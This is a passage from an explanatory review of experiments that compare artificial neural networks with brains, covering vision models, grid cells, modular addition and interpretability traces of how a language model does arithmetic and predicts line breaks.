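### Why a shared code for words is not shared reasoning

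These experiments don't test whether language models reason about numbers or people as we do. When a story mentions that a character has lost half her money, both the model and the listener may represent a quantity. Neither has to work out how much is left, and if both did, they could use different methods, as two people might when adding 36 and 59. An encoding model relates activity at one layer to activity in one voxel, so it doesn't test whether the steps before and after that activity are the same in both systems.

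Guo and colleagues draw this distinction themselves and leave claims about shared algorithms to future causal experiments. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) adds that vision researchers can check a network's layers against the known order of areas in the ventral stream, from V1 to IT. The stages of language processing in the brain are much less clear, so language researchers have no agreed way to tell a real correspondence between mechanisms from a superficial correlation.

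Many of these studies also look only at the brain's language network. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that similarity to this network stopped tracking models' capability while their reasoning was still improving, so a high similarity score is weak evidence about whether a model reasons as people do. A better test would record people's brain activity while they solve problems that have several possible methods, and check whether the model's activity passes through the same intermediate results in the same order.

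## Experiments that change the network, the image or the training

Brain scores and similarity measures are correlational, so a network's activity may vary with a brain's for reasons that have little to do with how either performs a task. Untrained language models, for example, predicted some brain recordings almost entirely through word position and word rate. More recordings of the same kind would have confirmed the match without showing the reason for it.

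An intervention changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. If a network predicts IT responses because it has learned to recognise objects, it should predict them less well before training. If it recognises objects by the same features as people, both should recognise an object in an image that keeps those features.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The simplest intervention is to skip the training. A network with random weights has the same layers and connections as the trained version, so any brain score it gets must come from its design, the images or the scoring method.

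Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, used RSA to compare nine vision networks with fMRI recordings from 24 people who saw 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. They tested each network with random weights and after training on ImageNet. In every test they weighted the network's layers to best match human IT. In half of the tests they also weighted the 100 principal components within each layer, which the table calls fitting. They checked the results on new pictures and people. The table gives the average share of explainable variance that the networks explained.

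| Network | Without fitting | With fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Trained | 0.19 or 0.21 (the paper gives both) | 0.48 |

Training alone raised scores less than one might expect, but fitting added about 0.27 to the trained networks' scores and only 0.09 to those of the untrained networks. Storrs and colleagues infer that training gives a network many of the features IT uses, but not in the same proportions. After training and fitting, all nine networks scored about equally well, although they ranged from 8 to 201 layers. These results are decent evidence that training on objects leads different designs to similar features, but they count against the stronger claim that the task also determines how much weight each feature gets.

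Training matters less in early visual areas. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) reports that an untrained network predicted V1 better than the trained version did, but predicted IT worse. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports the same advantage in V1 for a small network, with a correlation of 0.053 when untrained and 0.022 when trained. However, the network was trained on images 32 pixels wide and tested on images 224 pixels wide. At 32 pixels, the trained and untrained networks did not differ, so training probably had not made the network less like V1.

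Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner pose a more serious challenge. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they greatly enlarged the last layer of untrained networks, which improved predictions of brain responses far more for convolutional networks than for transformers. Some of the convolutional networks predicted responses in monkey IT about as well as a trained AlexNet, an early object-recognition network, and reached about 70% of AlexNet's score in higher areas of human visual cortex. Scrambling the pixels, so that each filter no longer covered a single patch of the picture, lowered the scores. But a classifier using the untrained features was far worse than AlexNet at categorizing scenes.

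If a network that can barely do the task predicts monkey IT as well as one that can, the score can't show that the task caused the resemblance. Elmoznino and Bonner's earlier simulations, which favoured networks with many dimensions, suggest why this might happen. AlexNet is now a weak standard of comparison, and training could still explain the gap in the human recordings. But any claim that a task makes networks brain-like needs a comparison with an untrained network of the same design and width.

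### Varying one ingredient at a time

Published networks usually differ in size, data and design at once, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing one factor at a time in a network that learns from images without labels. They report the results in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, the published version of the DINOv3 study.

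Training made the largest difference, raising the average correlation with fMRI recordings from 0.03 to 0.09 in the biggest network. Size mattered much less. In the 2025 preprint *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, increasing the network from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the correlation from 0.096 to 0.107. The biggest network was halfway to its final score after about 2% of its training, but by then it had already processed 800 million images. A person who saw a new picture every second for 16 hours a day would need about 38 years to see that many, so even if the network and the brain end up alike, they can't have learned in the same way.

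To test the effect of image type, the researchers trained three networks of the same design on 10 million images each. The first was trained on everyday photographs, the second on satellite pictures and the third on microscope pictures of cells. All three came to match the brain better during training, so part of the match must come from patterns common to very different kinds of image. The network trained on photographs matched best, perhaps because human vision also develops among everyday scenes. It may also have had an advantage because the people in the scanner were looking at photographs, which the other two networks hadn't been trained on. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

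Training also aligned the order of the layers with the timing of brain responses. At first, the deepest layers best predicted the earliest responses. By the end of training, early layers matched early responses and deep layers matched late ones.

The best evidence here for convergence comes from seven other vision networks of varied design, whose scores differed less after training than before it. The convergence view predicts this, although networks with equal scores can still differ in other ways.

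Raugel and colleagues also found that the brain regions a network matches last in training tend to be those that expand most between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88). They suggest that training might model some of the brain's development. However, a region's distance from V1 predicted the order of matching just as well (0.91), so both results may reflect the same gradient from simple to complex areas.

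### Training towards the brain and away from it

Another approach is to train on the brain recordings themselves. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, adjusted two speech models to predict fMRI recordings from three people listening to stories. The models' match with the brain rose by up to 50%, and the improvement carried over to new listeners and a new dataset. The tuned models also did better on tasks that involve meaning.

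As with foundation models trained on brain recordings, or networks trained on people's judgements of which pictures are alike, this gain is not evidence of convergence. But its size indicates that the original models had learned to fill in missing pieces of recorded speech without representing everything about a story that listeners' brains do.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes the reverse experiment. The researchers continued to train three language models (BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama) on stories that people had read in a scanner. At the same time, an added output layer learned to predict those people's brain activity. A step called gradient reversal flipped the sign of the training signal from this layer, so the rest of the model learned to make the prediction harder. Control models went through the same procedure with the brain images shuffled, so there was no real link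 between text and brain activity to remove.

The researchers kept only the pairs in which the model's match with the brain had fallen but its language-modelling performance had not. They tested both models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other skills. Overall, the misaligned models scored below the controls more often than above them. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with one set of recordings (p = 0.055), and the results were inconsistent with the other set, where the procedure had removed less. The drop looked largest for grammar and meaning, but it was not significant in any single area when averaged over all the models and recordings.

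The paper concludes that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, but there is a simpler explanation. The brain activity of someone reading a story depends on what the words mean and how they fit together, so a procedure that removes whatever predicts this activity will also remove information about meaning and grammar. Any model would need that information to do well on the tests, whether or not it works like a brain. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because removing whatever predicts shuffled recordings doesn't target any particular information. A better control would remove a similar amount of linguistic information that is unrelated to the brain recordings.

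The experiment also gives some evidence that networks can perform the same task equally well in different ways. The misaligned models were as good as their controls at language modelling on the same stories, but they matched the brain much less well. Good language modelling therefore doesn't guarantee brain-like activity, at least for small models and short texts.

A third way to intervene is to change the shape of a network's activity without using brain data. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, started from Muzellec and Kar's finding that networks predict IT neurons much better than the neurons predict networks. In many networks, the variance along the i-th principal component is roughly proportional to i^(−α). If α is 1, the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first, and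 if α is 1.5, it has about 3%. The researchers trained a network with an extra penalty,

λ·|α − α̂|,

which pushes α towards a chosen target α̂. Here λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With the highest values of α, the share of variance in the network's units that IT neurons could predict rose from 12% to 29%. The harmonic mean of this share and the share predicted in the usual direction, from network to brain, rose from about 20% to 31%. These rounded figures imply that the network-to-brain share fell from at least 44% to about 33%, a loss that Kostousov and colleagues describe as modest.

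A larger α concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions, which leaves less to predict from the 168 recording sites. The network may have become more predictable by dropping features that IT lacks, without gaining any that IT has. The result supports neither side, but it confirms that different training can reduce the asymmetry. The experiment used one kind of network, one layer and one set of recordings.

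### Pictures that only a network recognises

Researchers can also change the image instead of the network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Jenelle Feather, Guillaume Leclerc and colleagues borrowed an idea from colour science, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same. They chose a photograph and a layer of a network, then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the image produced almost the same activity in that layer as the photograph. Every later layer then receives almost the same input, so the network gives the adjusted image the same label as the photograph.

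If people ignored the same details as the network, they would recognise the picture too. They usually did when the researchers matched an early layer, but when they matched a late layer, the pictures often looked like noise or meaningless texture. The same happened with speech. Training networks to resist adversarial images made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though people still recognised them less well than the networks did. Brain scores poorly predicted which networks had metamers that people could recognise.

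This is strong evidence that networks and people recognise images in different ways. The networks had learned to treat some pictures as identical even though people find them completely different, and ordinary photographs had not revealed this. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, so networks also differ from one another in which pictures they treat as identical. The test works in only one direction, because nobody can yet build a picture that produces the same activity as a photograph throughout a person's IT and show it to a network.

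Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, used synthetic pictures to test which networks classify images more like people do. Two good networks agree on almost every ordinary picture of a digit, so such pictures can't be used to choose between them. The researchers therefore generated pictures that one network confidently classified as, say, a 3 and another as a 7, so that at least one of the networks had to disagree with any given person.

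On these pictures, networks that had seemed interchangeable differed widely in how well they predicted people's answers. The best predictors had learned what images in general look like, not just how to label them. None fully explained people's answers. So networks can classify ordinary pictures accurately in several ways, some closer to ours than others.

### Using pictures to control neurons

The most impressive result in favour of the networks comes from an experiment that used a model to control neurons. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo (2019) fitted an encoding model to neurons in monkey V4, then used it to design pictures that should make chosen neurons fire as strongly as possible. Many of the pictures made the neurons fire more strongly than any natural image had. The model therefore made useful predictions well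 outside the data used to fit it, which a chance correlation would be unlikely to do.

Later work suggests that this success depends on the model. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks that predict neurons well vary widely in how well they control those neurons. The networks that fail tend to produce pictures full of fine, high-frequency detail, to which the neurons hardly respond.

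Their explanation is that natural images test some of a model's weights much more than others. Suppose a neuron's response equals x₁, the strength of a broad shape in the image, and ignores x₂, the strength of a fine texture. Across natural images, x₁ has a standard deviation of 10 and x₂ has one of 0.1. A regression fitted to noisy recordings might wrongly estimate the response as x₁ + 3x₂, but the correlation between predicted and real responses to natural images would still be above 0.999.

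To drive the neuron, the researcher changes the picture in the direction that raises the predicted response fastest, adding three units of texture for every unit of shape. A change of total length 10 raises shape (x₁) by 3.2 and texture (x₂) by 9.5. The model predicts that the response will rise by 31.6, but the actual rise is 3.2. With the correct weights, a change of the same length would have raised the response by 10.

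Control is thus a stricter test than prediction, and a network that passes it has captured more of what a neuron responds to. A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have the wrong features or the regression may have combined the right ones badly. Wang and colleagues note that some networks that could not drive neurons could still predict which pictures made with other networks would drive them, which suggests that the regression is at least partly responsible. On this evidence, poor control doesn't show that a network and a brain use different mechanisms.

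### Adding recurrence and feedback

Most of the vision networks in these experiments are feedforward, so signals pass through them once, from the first layer to the last. The brain also has recurrent connections, which let neurons influence one another repeatedly, and feedback from later areas to earlier ones. *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution of core object recognition behavior* (Kar, Kubilius and colleagues, 2019) looked for signs that monkeys use these connections by comparing pictures that both monkeys and feedforward networks recognised with pictures that only the monkeys recognised.

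For the second group, the object's identity took about 30 milliseconds longer to become readable from IT. Feedforward networks also predicted the early part of IT's response better than the late part. These results suggest that the brain gives difficult pictures extra processing that these networks lack.

An experiment on the brain supports this. In *Fast recurrent processing via ventrolateral prefrontal cortex*, Kar and DiCarlo (2021) temporarily silenced part of the frontal lobe in monkeys while recording from IT. The late IT response then carried less information about the object, and the monkeys got worse at recognizing the pictures that normally took longer to process.

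These findings suggest that the brain and neural networks process pictures differently, at least for difficult pictures and ordinary feedforward networks. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because a loop that runs three times can do the same calculation as three identical layers in a row. Kar and colleagues also found that very deep feedforward networks predicted the late responses better than shallower ones. In Marr's terms, the brain and a deep network might share an algorithm but implement it differently.

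Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, added feedback to small networks that combined pictures with sounds. The networks had four visual areas, named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, and three auditory areas. Feedback multiplied a unit's ordinary input by a factor of at least 1, so it could strengthen a response but not start one. In one version, the direction of the connections came from human anatomical data, with visual areas driving auditory areas and receiving feedback from them. Another version reversed the connections between visual and auditory areas, and others set the directions at random.

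The version based on human anatomy relied more on vision. When an ambiguous picture came with a sound from a different category, it tended to choose the picture's category, as people often do. A version without feedback was about as accurate as the human-based version with a slightly stronger kind of feedback, but whether it relied more on vision or hearing varied with the task and its random starting weights.

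The way the networks divided work among their areas also varied. In the human-based version, visual areas reliably specialised in pictures and auditory areas in sounds. Without feedback, networks trained on the auditory tasks divided the work very differently between random starts. In one of the coin-toss versions, the area named V2 became an auditory area, and the network still performed well on every task.

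So these tasks have several good solutions, and the wiring helps determine which one a network finds. This counts against the idea that the task alone forces convergence, although the tasks were simple and the contravariance principle predicts little about simple tasks. The journal's editors rated the evidence in Tugsbayar and colleagues' study as "solid", but found only partial support for a general framework that predicts behaviour. The researchers have not yet compared their networks with brain recordings, so it is unknown whether this kind of feedback would improve the match with the late responses in IT.

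## Comparing the algorithms inside networks and brains

An intervention can show that a network and a brain do a task differently without showing how either does it. In a few cases, researchers have worked out the steps well enough to compare the algorithms directly.

### Edge detectors

The best and simplest match is edge detection. Vision networks trained on photographs usually develop edge-detecting units in their first layer, much like the neurons in V1. Both perform roughly the same calculation. They add up the brightness across a small patch of the scene, counting one side of the edge as positive and the other as negative, and respond only if the total is high enough.

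The usual explanation is efficient coding. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain that most theories of this kind have two parts, one that rewards a code for preserving information and one that penalises its cost. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied the idea to photographs. A simple version of their method looks for a set of patterns φ, and activities a for each image, that minimise

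‖image − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|.

The first term is the error in rebuilding the image from the patterns, and the second penalises total activity. Suppose a patch of 8 by 8 pixels is dark on the left and bright on the right, so that each pixel is either −1 or +1 relative to the average. A code with one unit per pixel needs a total activity of 64. A single unit whose pattern is the edge itself, scaled to the same length as the one-pixel patterns, needs an activity of only √64, or 8. Both codes rebuild the patch perfectly, but the penalty for the edge unit is an eighth as large. Photographs are full of edges because objects have outlines, so a code with a limited number of units works better if many of them represent edges.

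Detecting an edge is easy, so the contravariance principle, which concerns hard tasks, doesn't explain this match. More likely, it arises because brains and networks receive similar images and both benefit from encoding them efficiently. The match covers only one early step, and two systems that both start with edges could use them quite differently. Even untrained networks predict V1 fairly well.

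### Grid cells and the sense of position

The longest-running dispute about a shared algorithm concerns how animals keep track of where they are. In 2005, researchers described neurons near the rat's hippocampus that each fire at many locations, which together form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. These grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in the same module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and the lattice differs from module to module. Place cells, in the hippocampus itself, typically fire at a single location.

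Dorrell and Whittington review strong evidence that grid cells support path integration, which means updating one's position from one's own movements. For example, when researchers removed a receptor from the relevant region in mice, grid firing broke down but other location-sensitive cells kept working, and the mice got worse at tasks that depend on path integration.

A corridor with 12 positions, numbered from 0 to 11, shows why a grid suits this job. Place cells would need 12 neurons, one for each position. Seven grid cells are enough if three form a module whose firing repeats every three positions and four form another whose firing repeats every four. Each position then activates a different pair of cells, one in each module. Position 7 activates cell 1 in the first module and cell 3 in the second, the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and by 4. A step to the right moves the activity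 in each module on by one cell, to cells 2 and 0. The same rule works everywhere in the corridor, so the animal doesn't have to learn a separate update for each position.

In 2018, two groups reported that trained networks develop units resembling the brain's grid cells. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to work out their coordinates from a series of movements. Some units fired in grids, though often square ones, and others fired in bands. Andrea Banino and colleagues found grid-like units in a much larger network trained to navigate. This second result is open to doubt, because smoothed random noise may look just as grid-like by the usual measure.

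Ben Sorscher and colleagues got clear hexagons by training networks to predict the activity of simulated place cells instead of coordinates. The result depended on the shape they gave those cells. Each one fired most at its centre and was suppressed in a ring around it, a shape made by subtracting a wide Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve from a narrow one. If the two curves have widths σ₁ and σ₂ and the same total, the strength of a wave of spatial frequency k in this shape is

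exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2).

This is zero for very long waves, where the two terms cancel, and almost zero for very short ones. For widths of 10 and 20 centimetres, it peaks at a wavelength of about 65 centimetres, so predicting such cells pushes a network towards patterns that repeat at that distance. Waves of one length can form stripes, squares or hexagons, and requiring that firing rates not be negative favours hexagons. An ordinary Gaussian has no such peak, so it doesn't favour any particular spacing.

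Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022) objected in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that the grids came from choices like these, not from the task of tracking position. In many versions with more realistic place cells, the networks didn't develop grids. Sorscher and colleagues replied that grids appear reliably under the conditions their theory specifies and don't appear where it predicts none.

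That reply addresses the criticism that the result is fragile, but it also means path integration alone isn't enough to produce grids. Dorrell and Whittington don't think the need for carefully chosen settings is fatal, since the brain could use those settings. They consider the shape of the place cells a more serious problem, because ordinary Gaussians fit real place cells better and there is no evidence that the brain has the link this theory needs.

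Later work has restored support for part of the original claim. A model that only has to encode position efficiently may develop hexagonal firing, but the lattices of different cells are rotated relative to one another. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, as in animals. In 2023, Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others trained networks with no simulated place cells and obtained several aligned modules. Their training objective rewarded the networks for telling positions apart and preserving short distances, and it limited the networks' activity. The modellers still had to choose these requirements, which are much less specific than a ring of suppression around each place cell.

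Dorrell and Whittington also calculated which code works best under different requirements when neurons are scarce. A linear objective still rewards further separation of positions that are already easy to tell apart, while a nonlinear one mainly rewards separating those that are easily confused.

| Objective | Encoding position only | Encoding position and path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
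| Nonlinear | Cells that fire at several scattered locations | Several grid modules |

With plenty of neurons, place cells were best in all four cases. So each set of requirements has a good solution, and animals' grids match only one of these solutions. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) adds that a single recurrent network can develop both grid cells and place cells when it learns to predict its next sensory input from distorted earlier observations and its own movements. In some versions of the model, place cells dominate.

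### Grids that do no work

Networks and brains can have similar firing patterns but track position by different steps. In the leading account of how the brain tracks position, a bump of activity moves around each module of grid cells as the animal walks. Some grid cells respond only when the animal also faces a particular direction, and these cells push the bump that way. Estimates of the connections between these cells and the other grid cells match this account closely. Experiments have confirmed a simpler circuit of the same type in fruit flies, where a bump moves around a ring of neurons to track the fly's heading.

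Most of the trained networks can't be compared with this account, because their design leaves out the details of how movement updates position. In the networks that can be compared, two research groups found that the band-like units seemed to integrate the path, and that the networks could do this even without their grid cells. A 2025 analysis by Tianhao Chu and colleagues suggests this is because the network splits movement across the floor into movement along two directions and tracks each with a ring of units. It then apparently builds the grid from the bands because the training objective rewards grids.

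Dorrell and Whittington conclude that brains and standard trained networks seem to use "fundamentally different" mechanisms for path integration, and they regard the discrepancy as unsolved. Comparing firing patterns alone would have suggested the opposite, which makes this case particularly useful. The networks did arrive at a known biological mechanism, the ring, but flies use it for heading, while mammals are thought to use a different mechanism for position.

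### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Each module in the corridor example keeps track of a remainder. Small networks trained on modular addition do something similar, and researchers have studied them in unusual detail. Modular addition wraps around to zero at a fixed number, as a clock does at 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe a method that Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in one such network. The network places the numbers around a circle, so on a 12-hour clock 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding the angles gives 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network stores each angle A as cos A and sin A, so it can add two angles with identities such as

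cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

This requires multiplying numbers from one input by numbers from the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in its input.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add with a cycle of 59 and found that those with a fixed form of attention average the two points instead of adding the angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, as does the midpoint of 0 and 1. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to identify which line the midpoint is on to get the sum.

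The Pizza method can't reliably add two numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because the midpoint of every such pair is the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 33% of the sums right, compared with 91% when it had three.

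In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and Pizza networks use different algorithms for the same task. They downloaded both trained networks and examined groups of units in the layer after attention. If the Clock network had added angles, the points for all pairs of numbers should have formed the rim of a circle. In both networks, the points filled a disc, as expected from the Pizza method. They argue that the Clock is possible in principle but doesn't arise in practice. A network that received the two numbers side by side produced a doughnut-shaped surface, which they place in the same family as the disc because it becomes a disc when flattened in a certain way.

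*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes in more general terms what the networks share. In the corridor, a remainder of 1 after dividing by 3 and a remainder of 3 after dividing by 4 together identify position 7. The Chinese Remainder Theorem gives the conditions under which remainders can identify a number in this way. The networks use an approximate version. In one Pizza network, a group of units responds to roughly every fourth number, which leaves about 15 candidates out of 59, and other groups with different spacings narrow these down to one. The Clock network also combines groups with different spacings to identify a number.

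Whether there are one or two algorithms therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is, a difficulty that also arose with Marr's levels. It is better established that networks arrange the numbers on a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found this arrangement, even though a well-known theory of classifiers predicts that the numbers would all be equally far apart. These findings support the view that networks converge when given a simple, exactly defined task, at least if their designs are broadly similar.

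### The same output from different insides

Two further studies give clearer examples of networks that produce the same outputs but work differently inside. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compared an ordinary network for modular addition with one designed to share its parameters between sums that have the same answer. Both reached 100% accuracy. The study counted the independent ways in which small changes to the weights could alter each network's outputs. For addition modulo 5, the ordinary network had 100 and the other had 4. For addition modulo 11, they had 1,210 and 10.

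The ordinary network can therefore change its answer to 1 + 3 without changing its answer to 2 + 2, while the other network can't. A perfect score doesn't show which kind of network produced it. But for the two smaller cycles tested, the counts were the same before training as after, so they reflect the networks' designs and don't show that training led to different solutions.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares networks that each draw one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website that produced variations on the images its visitors liked best, over many rounds of selection. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures. The outputs were nearly identical, but the Picbreeder networks were much more orderly inside. In the Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open and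 close the mouth. Similar changes to its trained counterpart tended to distort the whole picture.

These networks are tiny and each produces only one output, so the study can't show how common such disorder is in large models. It does show that a theory about equal outputs must specify which outputs are meant, because the two skull networks produce the same skull but different versions of a slightly altered one.

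### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Large language models also do arithmetic, though nobody designed them for it. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one approximate and one exact, and Anthropic's researchers traced the main steps on each. The company's *Circuit Tracing* describes how they replace parts of the model with a more interpretable imitation, made of features that each respond to something specific. They then map how these features influence one another on a particular input.

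On the approximate path, features that respond to numbers of roughly the right size lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for totals near 92. On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of last digits, which activates a feature for totals ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give 95.

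A child using the school method carries the 1 so that the tens come out right. The model doesn't need to carry, because its rough total already includes that ten, and this total can be off by up to four without changing the answer. The model's explanation that it carries the 1 is therefore inaccurate.

The model also uses the same features outside explicit sums. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it has to predict the year of publication. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 is active. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does part of the addition and isn't just active at the same time.

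Llama-3.1-8B seems to reuse its arithmetic even more widely. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues finding that it uses one mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama uses circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, whereas a network trained only on months might use a circle of 12. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 and must then convert 14 into February.

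Those periods probably reflect how people write numbers more than addition itself. The models also somewhat resemble people who have memorised single-digit sums. But we have no equally detailed trace of a human brain adding 36 and 59 to compare with the model's two paths.

### Counting characters and sensing walls

Anthropic's researchers did compare another of the model's mechanisms with neurons. Some documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts the text must also predict the line breaks. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives tokens that aren't labelled with their length in characters. In one example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight are left,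 so the model predicts a line break.

Ten features track the number of characters so far in the line. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges. Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells in an animal running along a track, and note that biological representations of number also become less precise as numbers grow. Other features respond when the end of the line is a certain distance away, much as boundary cells in the brain respond at a certain distance from a wall.

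The ten features trace a curve through about six dimensions. The model has one such curve for the current position and another for the line width. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate one curve so that each position lines up with a slightly greater width. These heads then respond strongly when the line is nearly full. One head's output alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so several heads use different offsets and the model adds their outputs.

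The researchers tested this by altering the activity in those six dimensions, which changed where the model broke the line. They also found a kind of optical illusion. In some computer files, "@@" marks a place where a line might sensibly start. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary text, some of the heads that count characters attended to it, and the model became much less likely to break the line in the right place.

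Gurnee and colleagues don't claim an exact match with neurons, and their comparison is mostly about representations. They show that packing many positions into a few dimensions, while keeping neighbours similar and others distinct, naturally produces a rippling curve like the model's. Any system with limited capacity faces a similar trade-off, so the likeness to place cells may have the same sort of cause as the likeness in edge detectors. The steps that produce the count look much less familiar, since they rely on tokens, which an animal on a track doesn't have. Some of the heads multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by an average length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens.

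It is also unclear how common the mechanism is among language models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the task with openly available models and found that size alone did not determine how well they predicted line breaks.

### Do brains learn as networks do?

A network and a brain could also share an algorithm for learning, even if they learn different things. Most networks learn by backpropagation. After the network produces an output, the training program works backwards from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The results, called gradients, determine how the weights change.

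The standard form of backpropagation needs feedback connections that mirror the forward ones, which the cortex doesn't appear to have. Theorists have proposed versions that avoid this requirement, in which neurons carry error signals back from higher areas to lower ones. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for such signals in people. They fitted encoding models to predict brain responses to photographs from a vision network's gradients as well as its activity, using fMRI from eight people and magnetic recordings (MEG) from four.

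As usual, the further a brain area was from V1, the deeper the network layer whose activity best predicted it (a correlation of 0.35), and the activity of deeper layers matched later responses. If each area carried error signals for its own layer, the gradients should have shown the same spatial pattern, but their correlation was −0.27. Error signals should also appear after the forward pass, starting with the last layer, but the gradients of all layers matched the brain best at the same moment, when the last layer's activity also matched it best.

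In eight different networks, the gradients still predicted some brain activity that the network's ordinary activity did not, mostly in higher visual areas and at later times. Raugel and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the brain's learning has something in common with backpropagation, but they conclude that brains and networks probably learn similar representations in fundamentally different ways.

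The evidence is stronger against one simple version of backpropagation than against the whole family. The gradients depend on the network's own training objective, so a brain that used backpropagation for a different objective would have different error signals. Both spatial correlations are weak, and fMRI and MEG can't detect changes at individual connections. Even so, the study is a useful warning against treating a match between layers and brain areas as evidence about how either came to be that way.

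### Few cases, chosen for their clarity

Researchers understand the calculation in both networks and brains for very few of these comparisons. They understand it reasonably well in both for edge detectors and path integration. For addition, they have detailed traces only of networks, and for line length, they compare the network with the firing of neurons that do a different job.

The cases are also skewed towards mechanisms that are easy to identify. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have clear mechanisms. Neuroscientists noticed grid cells because their firing is strikingly regular. Modular addition became a popular task to study partly because its mathematics is simple enough to recognise inside a network. Less orderly mechanisms may be just as common, but they are harder to identify, and papers about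 them are less satisfying.

It may be impossible to correct this by checking everything. The essay *Trading places* in The Transmitter reports that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A circuit of 30 neurons has over a billion subsets that a researcher could silence. The essay also warns of "localization illusions", in which an intervention changes behaviour as expected but the researcher has attributed the behaviour to the wrong part of the network.

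Choosing tasks for their clarity probably makes convergence look more common than it is, because tasks with a neat mathematical structure tend to have fewer good solutions. Path integration is one of the neatest tasks studied, yet standard trained networks solved it by different steps from those the brain seems to use. This is stronger evidence against convergence than the same result on a less structured task would be.

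## Comparing behaviour and errors

Behaviour is much easier to compare than internal algorithms, because researchers can test any system that answers questions, including commercial models whose internal activity outsiders can't record. But it is hard to work out what similar behaviour implies about the process behind it.

### Counting shared mistakes

Shared correct answers are weak evidence that a person and a network work in similar ways. If both label a photograph "cat", the most likely reason is that it shows a cat. But if both mistake the same blurred cat for a kettle, they probably picked up on something similar in the picture. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this idea into a measure called error consistency, the extent to which two observers make errors on the same pictures.

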